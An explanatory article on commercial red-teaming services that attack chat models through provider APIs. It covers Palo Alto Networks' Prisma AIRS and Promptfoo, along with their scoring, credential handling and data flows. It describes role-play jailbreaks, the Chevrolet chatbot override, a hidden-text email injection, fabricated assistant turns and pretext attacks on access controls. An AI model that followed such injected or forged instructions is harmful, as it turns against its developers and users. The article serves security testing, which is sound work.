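# Third-party red-teaming services that test chat models through provider APIs

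## What is tested, and by whom

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to find its failures before an adversary does. For a while, the companies that train large language models did most of this work. They hired panels of people to make a new model misbehave before its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Panels are inventive but expensive, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) adds that crowds of hired attackers can fall back on templates without covering much new ground.

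Software has since taken over much of the work. A program sends hostile prompts to a chat model, sometimes thousands of them, through the same application programming interface (API) that any paying developer uses, and counts how often the model complies. A red-teaming service is an outside party that attacks models or applications in this way, with software or with staff. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The customer is the organisation that orders or runs the test, usually because it is building something on the model.

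### A single request

All of these tests work by calling a chat-completion endpoint, a web address that accepts a list of messages and returns the model's next message. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives nearly the smallest possible example. The caller posts a short block of structured text to the address. Its header contains the provider key, a secret string that authenticates the call and bills it to an account. The body names a model, here gpt-6-astra, and lists two messages. The first has the role "developer" and tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, and the second has the role "user" and contains only the word "Hello!". The response contains a message with the role "assistant" that returns the greeting and offers help. It also includes the reason the model stopped and a count of tokens, the fragments of words by which providers meter text, with 19 in the input and 10 in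 the output.

A message with the "developer" role holds instructions that the model should follow regardless of what the user writes. On OpenAI's newer models it replaces the older "system" message, though such instructions are still commonly called a "system prompt". User messages come from the person using the model, and assistant messages come from the model itself. A "tool" message gives the model the output of software it has called, such as a search tool.

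However, the caller fills in every role, so the format doesn't prove who wrote each message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* expressly allows synthetic assistant messages, which are replies the model never gave. An attacker using the API can therefore fabricate earlier replies in which the model agreed to something, which someone typing into an ordinary chat window normally can't do.

Moving a test from one provider to another takes little work. According to Google's *OpenAI compatibility*, code written for OpenAI's format can reach a Gemini model after changes to three lines: the API key, the address and the model's name. Anthropic's own format differs a little more, because it puts the key under another header and the system prompt in a separate field, but a scanner can handle this with a small adapter.

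Providers may add a separate content filter that blocks prompts or responses. When OpenAI's filters have removed something, the API reply gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping, whereas a model that declines in its own words may have come to a natural stop. Recording this reason helps a tester tell which of the two defences protected the user.

Each request to the endpoint is independent, as OpenAI explains in its guide to conversation state, so a program that continues a chat must resend all of it, including the model's replies. This makes long attacks expensive. If every prompt and reply is 200 tokens long, ten unrelated prompts use 2,000 input tokens, while one conversation of ten exchanges uses 20,000, because each request repeats all the earlier messages and the last contains nineteen (this ignores any discount for repeated text).

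All three providers now also offer some form of stored conversation, so the caller doesn't have to resend earlier turns, though OpenAI still charges for the earlier tokens. Google's *Interactions API* restores only the inputs and outputs of earlier turns, and the caller has to supply the system instruction and tools again each time. If a test program omits the system instruction on the second turn, it will be attacking a model that has none. Anthropic's stored conversations, still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request, which could interrupt a slow attack.

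### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a model trained never to swear might refuse a direct request for a curse, but supply one when asked what the pirate in a school play shouts when he stubs his toe. In March 2023, the chat platform Discord launched Clyde, a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide from a vendor of testing tools, recounts how users then got forbidden content out of Clyde by presenting their requests as role play.

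Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Say a developer has set up a model to translate whatever it receives into French. Someone submits a paragraph that ends by asking for a limerick about a cat, and the model writes the limerick. The limerick is acceptable content, so no safeguard has failed, but the submitter has changed a task that was the developer's to set. The attack works because the developer's instructions and the material to translate both reach the model as text, and the model has no sure way to tell them apart.

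Jailbreaks and injections are not always easy to tell apart. Chris Bakke gave a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot a new objective and got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. Promptfoo counts this as a jailbreak, but on the definitions above it looks more like an injection, because Bakke overrode the dealer's instructions, and the provider's safeguards aren't meant to prevent underpriced car sales.

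Bakke typed his instructions himself. In an indirect injection, the attacker instead hides them in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's emails, and one of them contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to finish with a weather forecast. The assistant follows the instruction and adds a forecast to the summary. An attacker could use the same method to tell the assistant to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

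A tester can carry out jailbreaks on the actual model through the bare endpoint, because they need only a prompt and a reply. Indirect injection needs a channel for untrusted material, such as a mailbox or web browser, which a bare chat model lacks. Promptfoo accordingly lists indirect injection among the weaknesses that appear only after a model is connected to a larger application.

The tester can still stage the attack by writing the poisoned email, putting it into the list of messages as though a tool had fetched it, and checking whether the model follows its instructions. This simulation measures how readily the model follows instructions in the text it reads. It can't show whether the customer's application would ever have fetched that email, or what the model could have done next with its actual tools.

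### The model, the chat product and the application

A target is the model or application under test, as reached at one address with one configuration. The definition is this specific because three quite different things can share a brand name.

One target is the model behind the API. The tester chooses the settings and whether to write a system prompt, and these choices are part of the target. For example, OpenAI's endpoint lets the caller add a moderation model that either scores or blocks prompts and replies, and a request with blocking on is a different target from one without it. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that behaviour can change between snapshots, the dated versions of a model, and advises developers to pin one. A result reported under a model name without a snapshot is therefore hard to repeat later.

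In a consumer product such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app, the provider writes the instructions and chooses the tools, memory and filters around the model, and it can change any of them without telling a tester. A jailbreak rate measured through the API with an empty system prompt could therefore be higher or lower than the consumer product's rate.

Customers usually care about their own application, which consists of the model plus a system prompt, often some documents and tools, and any checks the developers have added. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a small application that deliberately lacks one such check. NVISO, a security company, gave a chatbot mock tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending email, all of which returned made-up data. Ordinary users were supposed to have only the weather tool, but no code enforced this. The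 application put a short text before each message stating what the user was allowed to do, and relied on the model to comply. In one successful attack, the user claimed to be new in procurement and asked for a file of airline contract rates, and the model returned what it presented as the contents.

That hole was in the application, so no test of the bare model could have found it. A line of code that checked the user's permissions would have closed it. Promptfoo argues on similar grounds that application weaknesses are likely to cause the greatest technical risks for most developers. The company makes tools for testing applications, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it. Promptfoo also advises testing the system end to end, in an environment close to the live one.

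The three are becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic now sells both plain access to its models and a ready-made agent harness hosted on its own infrastructure. Google's newer interface offers both simple models and research agents through one endpoint. A call to a provider's API may therefore reach an agent rather than a model alone.

### How a run works and how it is scored

An automated run commonly involves three language models. NVISO describes an adversarial model that writes an attack tailored to the application's purpose, a target that responds, and a grader that decides whether the attack worked. In more advanced systems, the adversarial model receives the grader's decision, rewrites the prompt and tries again.

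The tester sees the model's inputs and outputs but has no access to its weights, the numbers set during training. The tester therefore can't compute an attack directly from the weights, although Purpura and colleagues note that a few attacks computed on open models have also worked on closed ones.

A single-turn attack consists of one message. A multi-turn attack adapts over several messages in a conversation, typically starting with harmless questions and using the model's earlier answers to go further. Purpura and colleagues also count attacks that repeatedly reword one prompt and start over as multi-turn, but these are better treated separately because the target may never see more than one message at a time. Costs vary accordingly, and Promptfoo estimates that a single run costs between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

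A judge is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be as crude as a list of words to look for in the reply or as elaborate as NVISO's grader, and it makes mistakes.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. Each service decides how to count both, so one service may record an attack that works on the tenth try as one success out of one, and another may record it as one out of ten.

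In NVISO's run, correcting a single verdict doubled the measured attack success rate. The grader marked 93.33% of the test cases as passed, meaning that the application had resisted the attack. A person then reviewed the results and found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. The 6.67-point difference implies that there were fifteen cases, so the number of successful attacks rose from one to two. With a strategy that reworks its prompts over repeated attempts, the corrected pass rate was 73.3%, or four successful attacks. That is probably a real improvement for the attacker, but the same prompt can fail several times and then work, and with fifteen cases a difference of two could also be luck.

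### Four parties, three arrangements

Besides the customer, the red-teaming service and the provider, there is a fourth party, the supplier of the attacking or judging model. A customer that builds on Gemini may hire a service that uses an OpenAI model to write attack prompts and an Anthropic model to judge the responses. OpenAI and Anthropic then receive some of the test content, although neither has a part in the customer's product. Test content is everything the test creates or collects, including system prompts, application descriptions, attacks, responses and verdicts. One company can also fill two roles, as when a provider uses one of its models to attack another. A research group that compares models on its own initiative is in effect its own customer.

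Whoever runs the testing software needs access to the target, which often includes a provider API key. A service can run everything itself, in which case its servers send the attacks and store the results, and the customer supplies the target's address and a means of access. Prisma AIRS, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, can work this way.

The work can also be split between the vendor and the customer, as with Promptfoo's tool. The vendor's servers write the attacks and the customer's machine sends them to the target, so the API key can stay with the customer. The vendor needs some description of the application to write good attacks.

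A customer can also install open-source software such as garak or PyRIT instead of using a service. This shares the least data with other companies, provided that the attacking and judging models also run on the customer's own machines. If the judge runs behind another company's API, that company still receives every response the judge grades.

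## A hosted scan from start to finish: Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks runs Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming tests entirely from its own servers. The customer describes the target once in a web form and can then order repeated scans. The example here is a scan of a model behind OpenAI's chat-completion endpoint.

### Connecting the target

Palo Alto Networks' *Open AI and Hugging Face Connection Method* describes the form step by step. The customer first specifies whether the target can receive files or images in addition to text. The customer then enters the provider key, the endpoint's address and the model's name, and chooses whether to turn on streaming, in which the model returns its reply piece by piece.

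The customer then edits the request itself, which is in JSON, a text format for structured data. A minimal request that already works might look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of France?"}
  ]
}
```

To turn it into a template, the customer replaces the question with a placeholder:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
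  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "{INPUT}"}
  ]
}
```

During the scan, the service puts each attack where `{INPUT}` stands.

The service also has to find the model's words in what comes back. It has a ready-made response template for OpenAI. For other endpoints, Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method* tells the customer to paste in a sample response and replace the model's text with a second placeholder. Cut down to the fields that matter here, an OpenAI-style response becomes:

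```json
{
  "choices": [
    {
      "message": {"role": "assistant", "content": "{RESPONSE}"},
      "finish_reason": "stop"
    }
  ]
}
```

The service uses the text at `{RESPONSE}` to decide whether an attack succeeded. The reason the model stopped is in a different field, which matters for blocked replies.

The request template above has no system prompt, so a scan with it tests the bare model. To test the model with a system prompt, a customer adds the prompt as another message. Palo Alto Networks advises customers who want to compare two system prompts to create two otherwise identical targets. It gives the same advice for comparing settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary.

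Attacks that run over several messages also need a setting for the role name that labels the model's replies when the service resends earlier messages. OpenAI calls this role "assistant" and Gemini uses "model". If the name is wrong, the endpoint may reject the request, and the multi-turn part of the scan then tests nothing.

### Rate limits, filters and validation

The customer can enter the maximum number of requests per minute, the error code the endpoint returns when a caller exceeds its limit, and a sample of the error. These fields are optional, but a scan without them may send attacks faster than the provider accepts them, so that some never reach the model. If the customer's live application uses the same account, its users may see errors too.

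The service recognizes a temporary refusal by its error code. *Error Signals*, Palo Alto Networks' guide for customers who connect a target with their own script, describes how the service handles different failures. After a rate-limit error, the service waits and tries again. If the target rejects the credentials, the service discards any stored login and retries once. When a content filter blocks a response, the service records the turn as filtered and doesn't retry.

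Another optional field holds the error code for a content filter. If it is left blank, the service may mistake a block for a malfunction. Even with the code, the service will probably miss some blocks, because many filters don't return an error. They send an ordinary response with status code 200 (success) and put a flag somewhere in it. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that its service has no general way to detect these blocks. OpenAI's "content_filter" stop reason is one such flag, so a customer scanning an OpenAI model may need a script that looks for it.

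The customer then presses a button to validate the target and can't continue until validation succeeds. This catches a mistyped address or an expired key before hundreds of attacks fail for the same reason. Customers can also create targets by command from Cortex XSOAR, the company's automation software, where validation is off by default.

### What the service learns about the target

For every target, the customer must provide an industry and a use case, such as customer service, and may add the names of competitors. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Targets*, the service uses this background to tailor its attacks. A bank's assistant and a homework tutor can fail in different ways, and generic attacks would miss many of them. The requirement is a little awkward for a bare model, which has no industry. The customer has to describe the product it plans to build, although the scan doesn't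 include that product.

The customer can also upload documents that describe the target's purpose, the topics it should discuss and what its normal responses look like. The judge uses them when it evaluates the results, which Palo Alto Networks says helps reduce false positives. Without them, the judge might mark a pharmacy assistant's reply about maximum doses as a failure, even though the assistant is meant to give such replies. But if the documents describe too much as normal, the judge may pass a reply that it should have flagged.

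In the last option, agentic profiling, a software agent asks the target about its business use, capabilities and technical architecture before the scan. The service gives the resulting profile to the attacking agent in later scans. This means the customer has less information to type in, but the profile may contain mistakes because language models often describe themselves inaccurately. A model with no system prompt can also provide little information about any business.

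### Three ways to attack

Palo Alto Networks' *Scans* describes three kinds of scan. The simplest uses a library of prepared attacks. Its security prompts each use a technique such as role play, a cipher that disguises the request, or an attempt to extract the system prompt. Its safety prompts mostly ask directly for harmful material, for example on making drugs or committing fraud. A compliance category groups the tests by published security frameworks.

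Each attack in the library has a severity from low to critical. The company's experts assign it subjectively, based on how sophisticated the technique is and how much harm the attack could do if it succeeded. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming* adds that the library changes every two weeks. These updates keep the library current but make results harder to compare over time, because an unchanged model may score differently next month against new attacks.

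In the second kind of scan, a language model writes the attacks and adapts them to the target's replies. The scan can run without customer input, in which case the model first prompts the target to describe its purpose and then sets its own goals. The customer can instead supply goals in plain English, such as getting the target to leak customer data, along with the name of the underlying model or the full system prompt. Palo Alto Networks calls a scan with the system prompt white-box testing, though the term usually implies access to a model's weights, which the service doesn't have.

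By default, Palo Alto Networks assigns six agents to each goal and allows conversations of up to ten turns, so a single goal can take up to sixty exchanges. If each conversation uses 20,000 input tokens, like the ten-exchange example earlier, the six would use 120,000. The customer pays the provider for these tokens in addition to whatever it pays for the scan.

The third kind uses the customer's own prompts. It suits a company worried about one particular failure, such as a sales assistant promising discounts. The service first uses its own models to identify each prompt's goal, which can take up to ten minutes. If they can't identify one, the customer has to write it, and the scan skips any prompt that still has no goal.

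### Credentials and private endpoints

The OpenAI form accepts only an API key. For other connections, Palo Alto Networks' *Configure Authentication for a Target* lists three methods. The service can send a static key or token in the header of each request, send a username and password in the body, or use OAuth 2.0, a standard in which it exchanges a client ID and secret for a short-lived access token.

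With OAuth, the service keeps the token in memory and replaces it five minutes before it expires. If the target rejects a token, the service fetches another and repeats the request. A long scan can therefore continue without anyone logging in again. A stolen token also expires fairly soon, but the service must also hold the longer-lived secret that it uses to obtain new tokens.

OpenAI's endpoint is open to the internet, but a customer's own application may be behind a firewall. The customer can set the firewall to admit the service's fixed IP addresses. Palo Alto Networks' *Network Channels* describes another option, a small program that runs inside the customer's network. The program opens an outgoing connection to the service, receives the attacks through it, passes them to the application and sends the responses back the same way. The customer doesn't have to open the firewall to incoming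 traffic and can close the connection at any time.

Each request also carries a header that identifies it as red-teaming traffic, so the customer can separate attacks from real users' requests in its logs. An application could treat requests with this header more strictly, which would invalidate the test, so developers should check that theirs doesn't.

### Reading the report

A report on a library scan opens with the overall attack success rate and a risk score from 0 to 100. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains that the score depends on how many attacks succeed and how severe they are, but gives no formula. Because the company judges severity itself, the score is more useful for comparing targets within Prisma AIRS than for comparing results across vendors.

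The service sends each attack several times but counts it as one success even if several attempts work. The rate therefore appears to measure the share of attacks that worked at least once, which can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt works. For example, if each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, five attempts per attack would give an expected rate of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Palo Alto Networks doesn't state how many attempts it makes.

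Below the summary figures, the customer can open any successful attack and read all the responses to it, sorted into errors, successes and failures. The customer can correct a wrong verdict and have the service recalculate the scores. The report keeps the original verdict, and the exported files show both verdicts, along with who made the change and when.

In library scans, these corrections also serve as feedback to the judge the next time it scores the same target. That should make the judge more accurate, but it may then apply different standards to scans before and after a fix, so part of an apparent improvement could come from the change in the judge. The CSV export lists every attempt, so a customer who needs a stricter comparison can score both sets of responses again.

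Reports on agent scans show whole conversations. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* explains that a multi-turn attack counts once, based on its final attempt. The agent starts with simple techniques and moves on to more elaborate ones, and the risk score reflects how many goals it achieved and how much effort each needed. Two targets with the same number of failures can therefore have different risk scores if one failed against simpler attacks.

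### Errors and blocked replies

In all of these reports, the attack success rate covers only attacks that yield a valid response and leaves out requests that end in errors. Say a scan sends 1,000 attacks, of which 45 succeed and 100 end in errors. Under Palo Alto's rule, the rate is 45 divided by 900, or 5.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 4.5%.

The higher figure is reasonable if the errors happened at random, for instance because the provider was briefly offline, since the missing attacks would then probably have succeeded about as often as the rest. The lower figure assumes that all of them would have failed. If all 100 had succeeded, the rate would be 145 out of 1,000, or 14.5%. A reader who knows only the headline figure of 5.0% can't tell how much uncertainty the errors add. There may also be many errors, because Palo Alto Networks' *Error Logs and Partial Scan Reports* lets customers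 generate reports from scans in which the target didn't respond to every attack.

Errors are more misleading when they depend on the attack, as they do when a content filter causes them. A block ought to count as a failed attack, because the user never receives the harmful content. Palo Alto Networks records such a turn as filtered but doesn't explain whether filtered turns count as valid responses when it calculates the rate. The report's categories don't settle this, because they include only errors, successes and failures. If the 100 errors in the example were blocks, the correct rate for the protected target would be 4.5%, but the report might show 5.0%.

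The difference could be larger. Suppose a customer adds a filter that blocks 500 attacks that the model would have refused anyway. The same 45 attacks succeed. If the service leaves the blocked attacks out of its calculation, the success rate rises from 4.5% to 9.0%, even though the target is no easier to attack.

Something similar may already happen when a filter returns an empty reply with a success code. A sample scan log from Palo Alto Networks shows errors with the message "Empty output received from target". The log doesn't give the cause, which could be a filter, a fault, or a model that called a tool and wrote no text. A customer can test this on its own target by sending a prompt that its filter reliably blocks and checking where the result appears in the report.

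### Netskope, SPLX and Enkrypt AI

Other hosted scanners are set up in much the same way. According to Netskope's *Creating a Target*, the customer chooses OpenAI from a list and enters a key and a model name. For services that aren't on the list, the key goes in a request header. Zscaler, which now owns SPLX's platform, asks for credentials suited to the type of connection and then tests the connection.

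Enkrypt AI lets customers start a test with a single API call, which can contain the provider key in its own field or in a header. It also offers a relay for models inside the customer's network, so they can stay off the public internet. But Enkrypt AI's sample request for this setup includes the internal model's access token, so a customer who follows it would still send that credential to Enkrypt AI.

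Netskope sends 60 requests per minute by default, so 1,000 single requests take about 17 minutes. Zscaler lets the customer set the maximum per minute. It normally sends several requests at the same time, but the customer can have it send them one at a time, which may help with an application that handles simultaneous users poorly. Enkrypt AI's sample request caps the number of prompts at 250 but has no field for how fast they are sent.

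The services also handle failures differently. Zscaler won't continue with a target until the connection works, whereas Netskope saves a target whose connection fails and labels it "Unverified". If a test later produces a large number of errors, Netskope cancels it, according to *Viewing Test Details*, which doesn't specify how many.

Netskope may also calculate its success rate differently from Palo Alto Networks. Netskope's *AI Red Teaming* describes the rate as a percentage of attack attempts and lists blocked, successful and errored attacks among the cases used to measure it. This suggests that errored attacks count toward the total, in which case the scan with 45 successes would score 4.5%, but Netskope doesn't give an explicit formula.

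Zscaler is clearer about content filters. The customer can enter its filter's message, either word for word or as a pattern, and Zscaler counts any matching reply as a passed test, meaning the attack failed. This only works if the customer knows every message its filter can produce.

### Where the keys are stored

Palo Alto Networks gives the most detail about stored credentials. For targets connected by REST, streaming or WebSocket, it keeps sensitive values separate from the other settings, in Google Secret Manager, a cloud service for storing passwords and keys. Prisma AIRS adds these values to each request during a scan.

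Palo Alto Networks doesn't mention key storage in its instructions for the OpenAI form, though the same arrangement may well apply. A customer who wants the documented arrangement could connect to OpenAI through the general REST method, whose instructions use OpenAI's address as an example. The company doesn't explain in either set of instructions how it encrypts keys or when it deletes them.

Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Privacy Datasheet* (2025) places the red-teaming service on Google Cloud in the United States. It promises in general terms to protect customer data in transit, in memory and at rest, but has no specific entry for provider keys. According to the datasheet, the company keeps benign model inputs and outputs for up to 14 days and malicious ones for up to ten years, even after a subscription ends. The datasheet doesn't define "malicious" for red teaming, where the attacks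 are malicious by design, so a customer should probably assume that the longer period covers much of its test content.

Netskope lets customers turn on "Obfuscation" for sensitive header values, but its instructions don't explain whether this encrypts the values or only hides them on the screen. They also don't explain how Netskope stores the key a customer enters for an OpenAI target. Zscaler's general connection instructions and Enkrypt AI's sample request show where a credential goes, but not how each company stores it. A customer can limit the damage from a stolen key by creating one just for the scan and revoking it afterwards.

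## Promptfoo: local calls, hosted attack generation, and what leaves the customer's machine

Promptfoo's open-source program runs on the customer's machine, so Promptfoo doesn't have to hold the customer's provider key, as Palo Alto Networks does for Prisma AIRS. But writing attacks and judging replies both require a language model, and customers who don't supply their own use one on Promptfoo's servers. Data sent to those servers now goes to part of OpenAI, which sells models itself and bought Promptfoo in March 2026.

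According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the customer's machine always makes the calls to the target, but attack generation and grading can each run locally or on Promptfoo's servers, depending on the settings. "Locally" here only means without Promptfoo's servers, since the model that writes the attacks may still be behind another company's API.

### One test case with the default settings

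Suppose a bank is building a chatbot on Claude that answers customers' questions about balances, cards and fees. The bank wants to know whether one customer could talk the chatbot into revealing another customer's records. Its configuration might include these lines:

```yaml
redteam:
  purpose: Helps retail customers with balances, cards and fees
  numTests: 5
  plugins:
    - bola
```

The purpose describes the application. In Promptfoo, a plugin is a kind of failure to test for. For example, `bola` (broken object level authorization) covers attempts to reach records that belong to someone else. The default is five test cases per plugin.

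When an employee starts the run, the program sends the purpose, the plugin's settings and the employee's email address to Promptfoo's servers, where a model writes the attacks. For example, the user in an attack might claim to look after an elderly mother's account and ask for her balance.

The program on the bank's machine sends this message to the chatbot and receives the reply without involving Promptfoo's servers. It reads the chatbot's access token from an environment variable, a named value stored on the machine outside the configuration file, and uses it only in the request to the chatbot.

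To grade an attack, the program sends the attack, the chatbot's reply and the grading criteria to Promptfoo's servers, where a model returns a verdict. If the attack worked, the reply contains the mother's balance, so Promptfoo receives the balance too.

The results stay on the bank's machine, but the program sends usage reports. According to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*, these include the commands a user runs, the software version and, if the local settings contain them, the user's ID and email address. They do not include prompts, replies or keys.

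Attacks that run over several messages can send more data to Promptfoo's servers. One of Promptfoo's strategies, or methods of delivering an attack, is `jailbreak:hydra`, which tries several paths through a conversation. The attacking model may need the chatbot's last answer to write the next message. Promptfoo's *Security Policy* lists conversation history and target responses among the data that hosted generation may receive, so the chatbot's replies could reach Promptfoo's servers during the attack, before any grading.

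Strategies also multiply the requests sent to the target. Promptfoo's *Remote Generation Errors* describes each test case as a seed that a strategy expands into many attempts. A run with 20 plugins starts from 100 seeds, and if a strategy sends 30 requests for each seed, the target receives 3,000. Promptfoo counts each of these requests as a probe. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) puts the free allowance at 10,000 probes a month.

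The `promptfoo redteam poison` command always sends whole documents to Promptfoo's hosted models, even when the customer has configured its own key. If the bank ran it on an internal lending manual, Promptfoo's servers would receive the complete manual and the goal of the attack.

### The same test with the bank's own key

If the bank sets the `OPENAI_API_KEY` environment variable, the program uses OpenAI models through the bank's account to write the attack and grade the chatbot's reply. The bank's machine still sends the attack to the chatbot. Promptfoo says its own servers then usually receive only telemetry. OpenAI receives the purpose, the attack and the reply, and handles them under its rules for API customers.

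The default therefore depends partly on which model a customer tests. A customer testing an OpenAI model has probably already set that variable to call the model, so its tests may bypass Promptfoo's servers without anyone choosing this. The bank's chatbot runs on Claude, so the bank's employees may have no OpenAI key on the machine. If so, their tests go to Promptfoo.

The key wouldn't be enough for the bank's configuration, however, because `bola` works only with Promptfoo's hosted models. The plugins for harmful content, bias, indirect prompt injection and particular industries, including finance, also require those models. Several strategies, including `jailbreak:hydra`, need the hosted service too. A bank would want many of these tests, so unless it buys the on-premises version, it can't make full use of the tool without sharing its description of the chatbot with Promptfoo.

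Promptfoo doesn't fully explain why these attacks need its servers. One likely reason is that commercial models often refuse to write hostile prompts. Promptfoo says these refusals are a common reason a run produces fewer tests than the customer requested.

The bank can still avoid sending replies to Promptfoo for grading. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* gives an example in which the company's servers generate the attacks and a model of the customer's choice grades the replies. With single-message attacks, Promptfoo would then receive the chatbot's purpose but not the mother's balance. If the bank used a hosted multi-turn strategy, Promptfoo might still need the replies to continue the conversation.

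Promptfoo's instructions for this setup are not entirely consistent. In *Configuring Inference*, the company says the `redteam.provider` setting controls only grading, but in its advice on missing tests it attributes them to refusals by the "redteam provider model", which implies that this model also writes attacks. A customer who needs to be certain should check the program's outgoing traffic in a trial run with invented data.

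### Why turning off remote generation doesn't isolate the network

Customers can also set `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION` to true. The program then stops falling back on Promptfoo's models to generate attacks, and plugins such as `bola` no longer run. But the program can still send telemetry, check accounts and licences, share results, synchronise with Promptfoo's cloud service and send test requests from the setup forms. It still contacts any outside model the customer has configured.

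A setting like this works only where Promptfoo's code checks it, whereas a firewall can block a connection no matter which part of the program tries to open it. If a feature ignores the setting and sends data to Promptfoo anyway, Promptfoo will usually treat this as a correctness or privacy bug, not a breach of a security boundary.

In an August 2025 copy of its FAQ, Promptfoo listed five environment variables that would "disable all outbound network requests". The company now describes a similar list in its *Frequently asked questions* as turning off only "common hosted features", and warns that the settings are not a network firewall. Opting out of telemetry still sends Promptfoo a one-time notice, which may include the user's email address, so that the company can count opt-outs.

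A customer who wants isolation therefore has to enforce it outside the program, for example by running it on a machine that can reach only the target and a local model. Employees need to know why the block is there, because Promptfoo's troubleshooting advice for when a corporate firewall stops the hosted service includes trying a personal network or a mobile hotspot. An employee who did this with the bank's configuration would bypass the bank's protection.

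### Keys in variables and keys in forms

When the Promptfoo program calls a model, it reads the API key from a local environment variable and sends it to that model's provider. Storing the key in that variable doesn't by itself give Promptfoo, the company, access to it.

By contrast, the program treats a key typed into a form for setting up or testing a target as part of the target's description, together with the web address, request headers and sample request. These forms use services that Promptfoo operates, and the company lists bearer tokens (strings that give access to whoever holds them) among the data its servers may receive through the forms. It advises against entering real secrets.

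That advice is hard to follow when the target requires a login, because a test request with a fake token will probably fail. The bank could issue a token that works only on a test copy of the chatbot and revoke it after setup. Or it could skip the form and write a configuration by hand that reads the token from an environment variable.

Pasting the key into the configuration file avoids the form, but the program may save the file's contents with the results, and a report that the bank later shares can include the target's configuration. Someone who steals a provider key can run up charges on the account, while a stolen chatbot token could expose whatever the chatbot can access.

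### "Your prompts never leave your machine"

Promptfoo's short descriptions of its tool are more reassuring than the detailed ones. In the README that introduces its code on GitHub, the company still says of evaluations that "your prompts never leave your machine". In its privacy notice, Promptfoo (2026) says that it has no access to customers' model requests or responses unless customers give it access. In its FAQ, the company answers "By default, no" when asked whether the tool forwards calls to an intermediate server, and adds that the tool stores results locally by default.

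The README's claim is too broad even for ordinary use, because a prompt to Claude has to leave the machine to reach Anthropic. As a claim about Promptfoo's servers, it fits the tool's other main function, in which developers run their own fixed tests and check the replies with simple rules. But red teaming with the default settings sends both the attacks and the chatbot's replies to Promptfoo for grading.

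The company reconciles these statements by treating the use of a hosted feature as consent to send it data. The privacy notice describes red teaming as opt-in, but the same sentence says that red teaming sends prompts to Promptfoo's servers unless users change the settings. The bank's employee opts in by starting a red-team run without a model of their own.

The FAQ now names the features that send data off the customer's machine, including hosted generation and grading, the setup and test forms, sharing, cloud synchronisation, hosted reports, telemetry and account checks. The answer is accurate, but a reader who stops at "By default, no" could easily conclude that a default red-team run keeps all data on the machine.

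### What the bank's tests would give away

Test content can be more sensitive than the chatbot's ordinary traffic. To get good attacks, the bank might expand its one-line purpose into a full description. It could write that the chatbot may refund one overdraft fee a year without asking staff, must hold transfers above £8,000 to new payees, and must never tell customers about this limit. Anyone who read the description could then avoid the hold by keeping transfers just below £8,000.

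The system prompt may contain the same rules in more detail. If the bank tests the bare model with its system prompt, the program may include the prompt in what it sends for grading. If the bank tests the finished application, the system prompt stays inside the application unless an attack extracts it, in which case the reply sent for grading contains it.

Replies may include personal data as well. A test of access controls tries to get the chatbot to reveal someone else's records, so a successful test on live accounts is a small data leak, and hosted grading sends the leaked records to another company. The bank can avoid this by filling a test copy with invented customers. If it builds test cases from real conversations, it has less control over what they contain, because users wrote them.

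The list of successful attacks is useful to a criminal until the bank fixes the chatbot. If 12 of 600 attacks worked, someone with the full results could use those 12 without making the 588 failed attempts that might have alerted the bank. A customer who never shares a report may still have exposed this list, because hosted grading gives Promptfoo's servers each attack, the chatbot's reply and the verdict.

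### Retention, shared reports and on-premises deployment

Promptfoo doesn't publish a retention period for the purposes, attacks and replies that its servers receive for generation and grading. Palo Alto Networks does publish retention periods for Prisma AIRS, including ten years for malicious content. The customer controls local results, but these include logs and caches as well as reports, so deleting a report may leave copies of its contents.

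The share command uploads results and creates a link to them. The link lasts two weeks, according to Promptfoo's *Sharing*. In a 2025 copy of these instructions, Promptfoo added that anyone with the link could view the results and that it permanently deleted the data afterwards. If the bank shared its results this way, anyone who was forwarded the link could see its working attacks for up to two weeks. The bank can disable the share button in the configuration, or colleagues can share results privately within the organisation through Promptfoo's cloud service.

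Promptfoo's privacy notice offers a business little protection. *Configuring Inference* places use of the open-source red-teaming tool under the notice, but the notice covers only people who use the services for personal, family or household purposes. It excludes data that Promptfoo processes for business customers, which those customers' own agreements would normally cover. If an employee tries the free tool at work before the bank has signed an agreement, neither may apply. The notice also concerns personal information, so it wouldn't protect the £8,000 rule.

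For complete isolation, Promptfoo sells an on-premises version of its enterprise product. The customer hosts both the program and the models, and Promptfoo says all plugins work without sending data to external servers. The bank could then run `bola` and the finance tests on its own network, but the model's provider would still receive the attacks because the chatbot calls Claude.

### OpenAI's purchase

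OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo. It said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and keep developing the open-source project (OpenAI, 2026). Neither company disclosed the terms. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites a valuation of about $119 million from the data company PitchBook.

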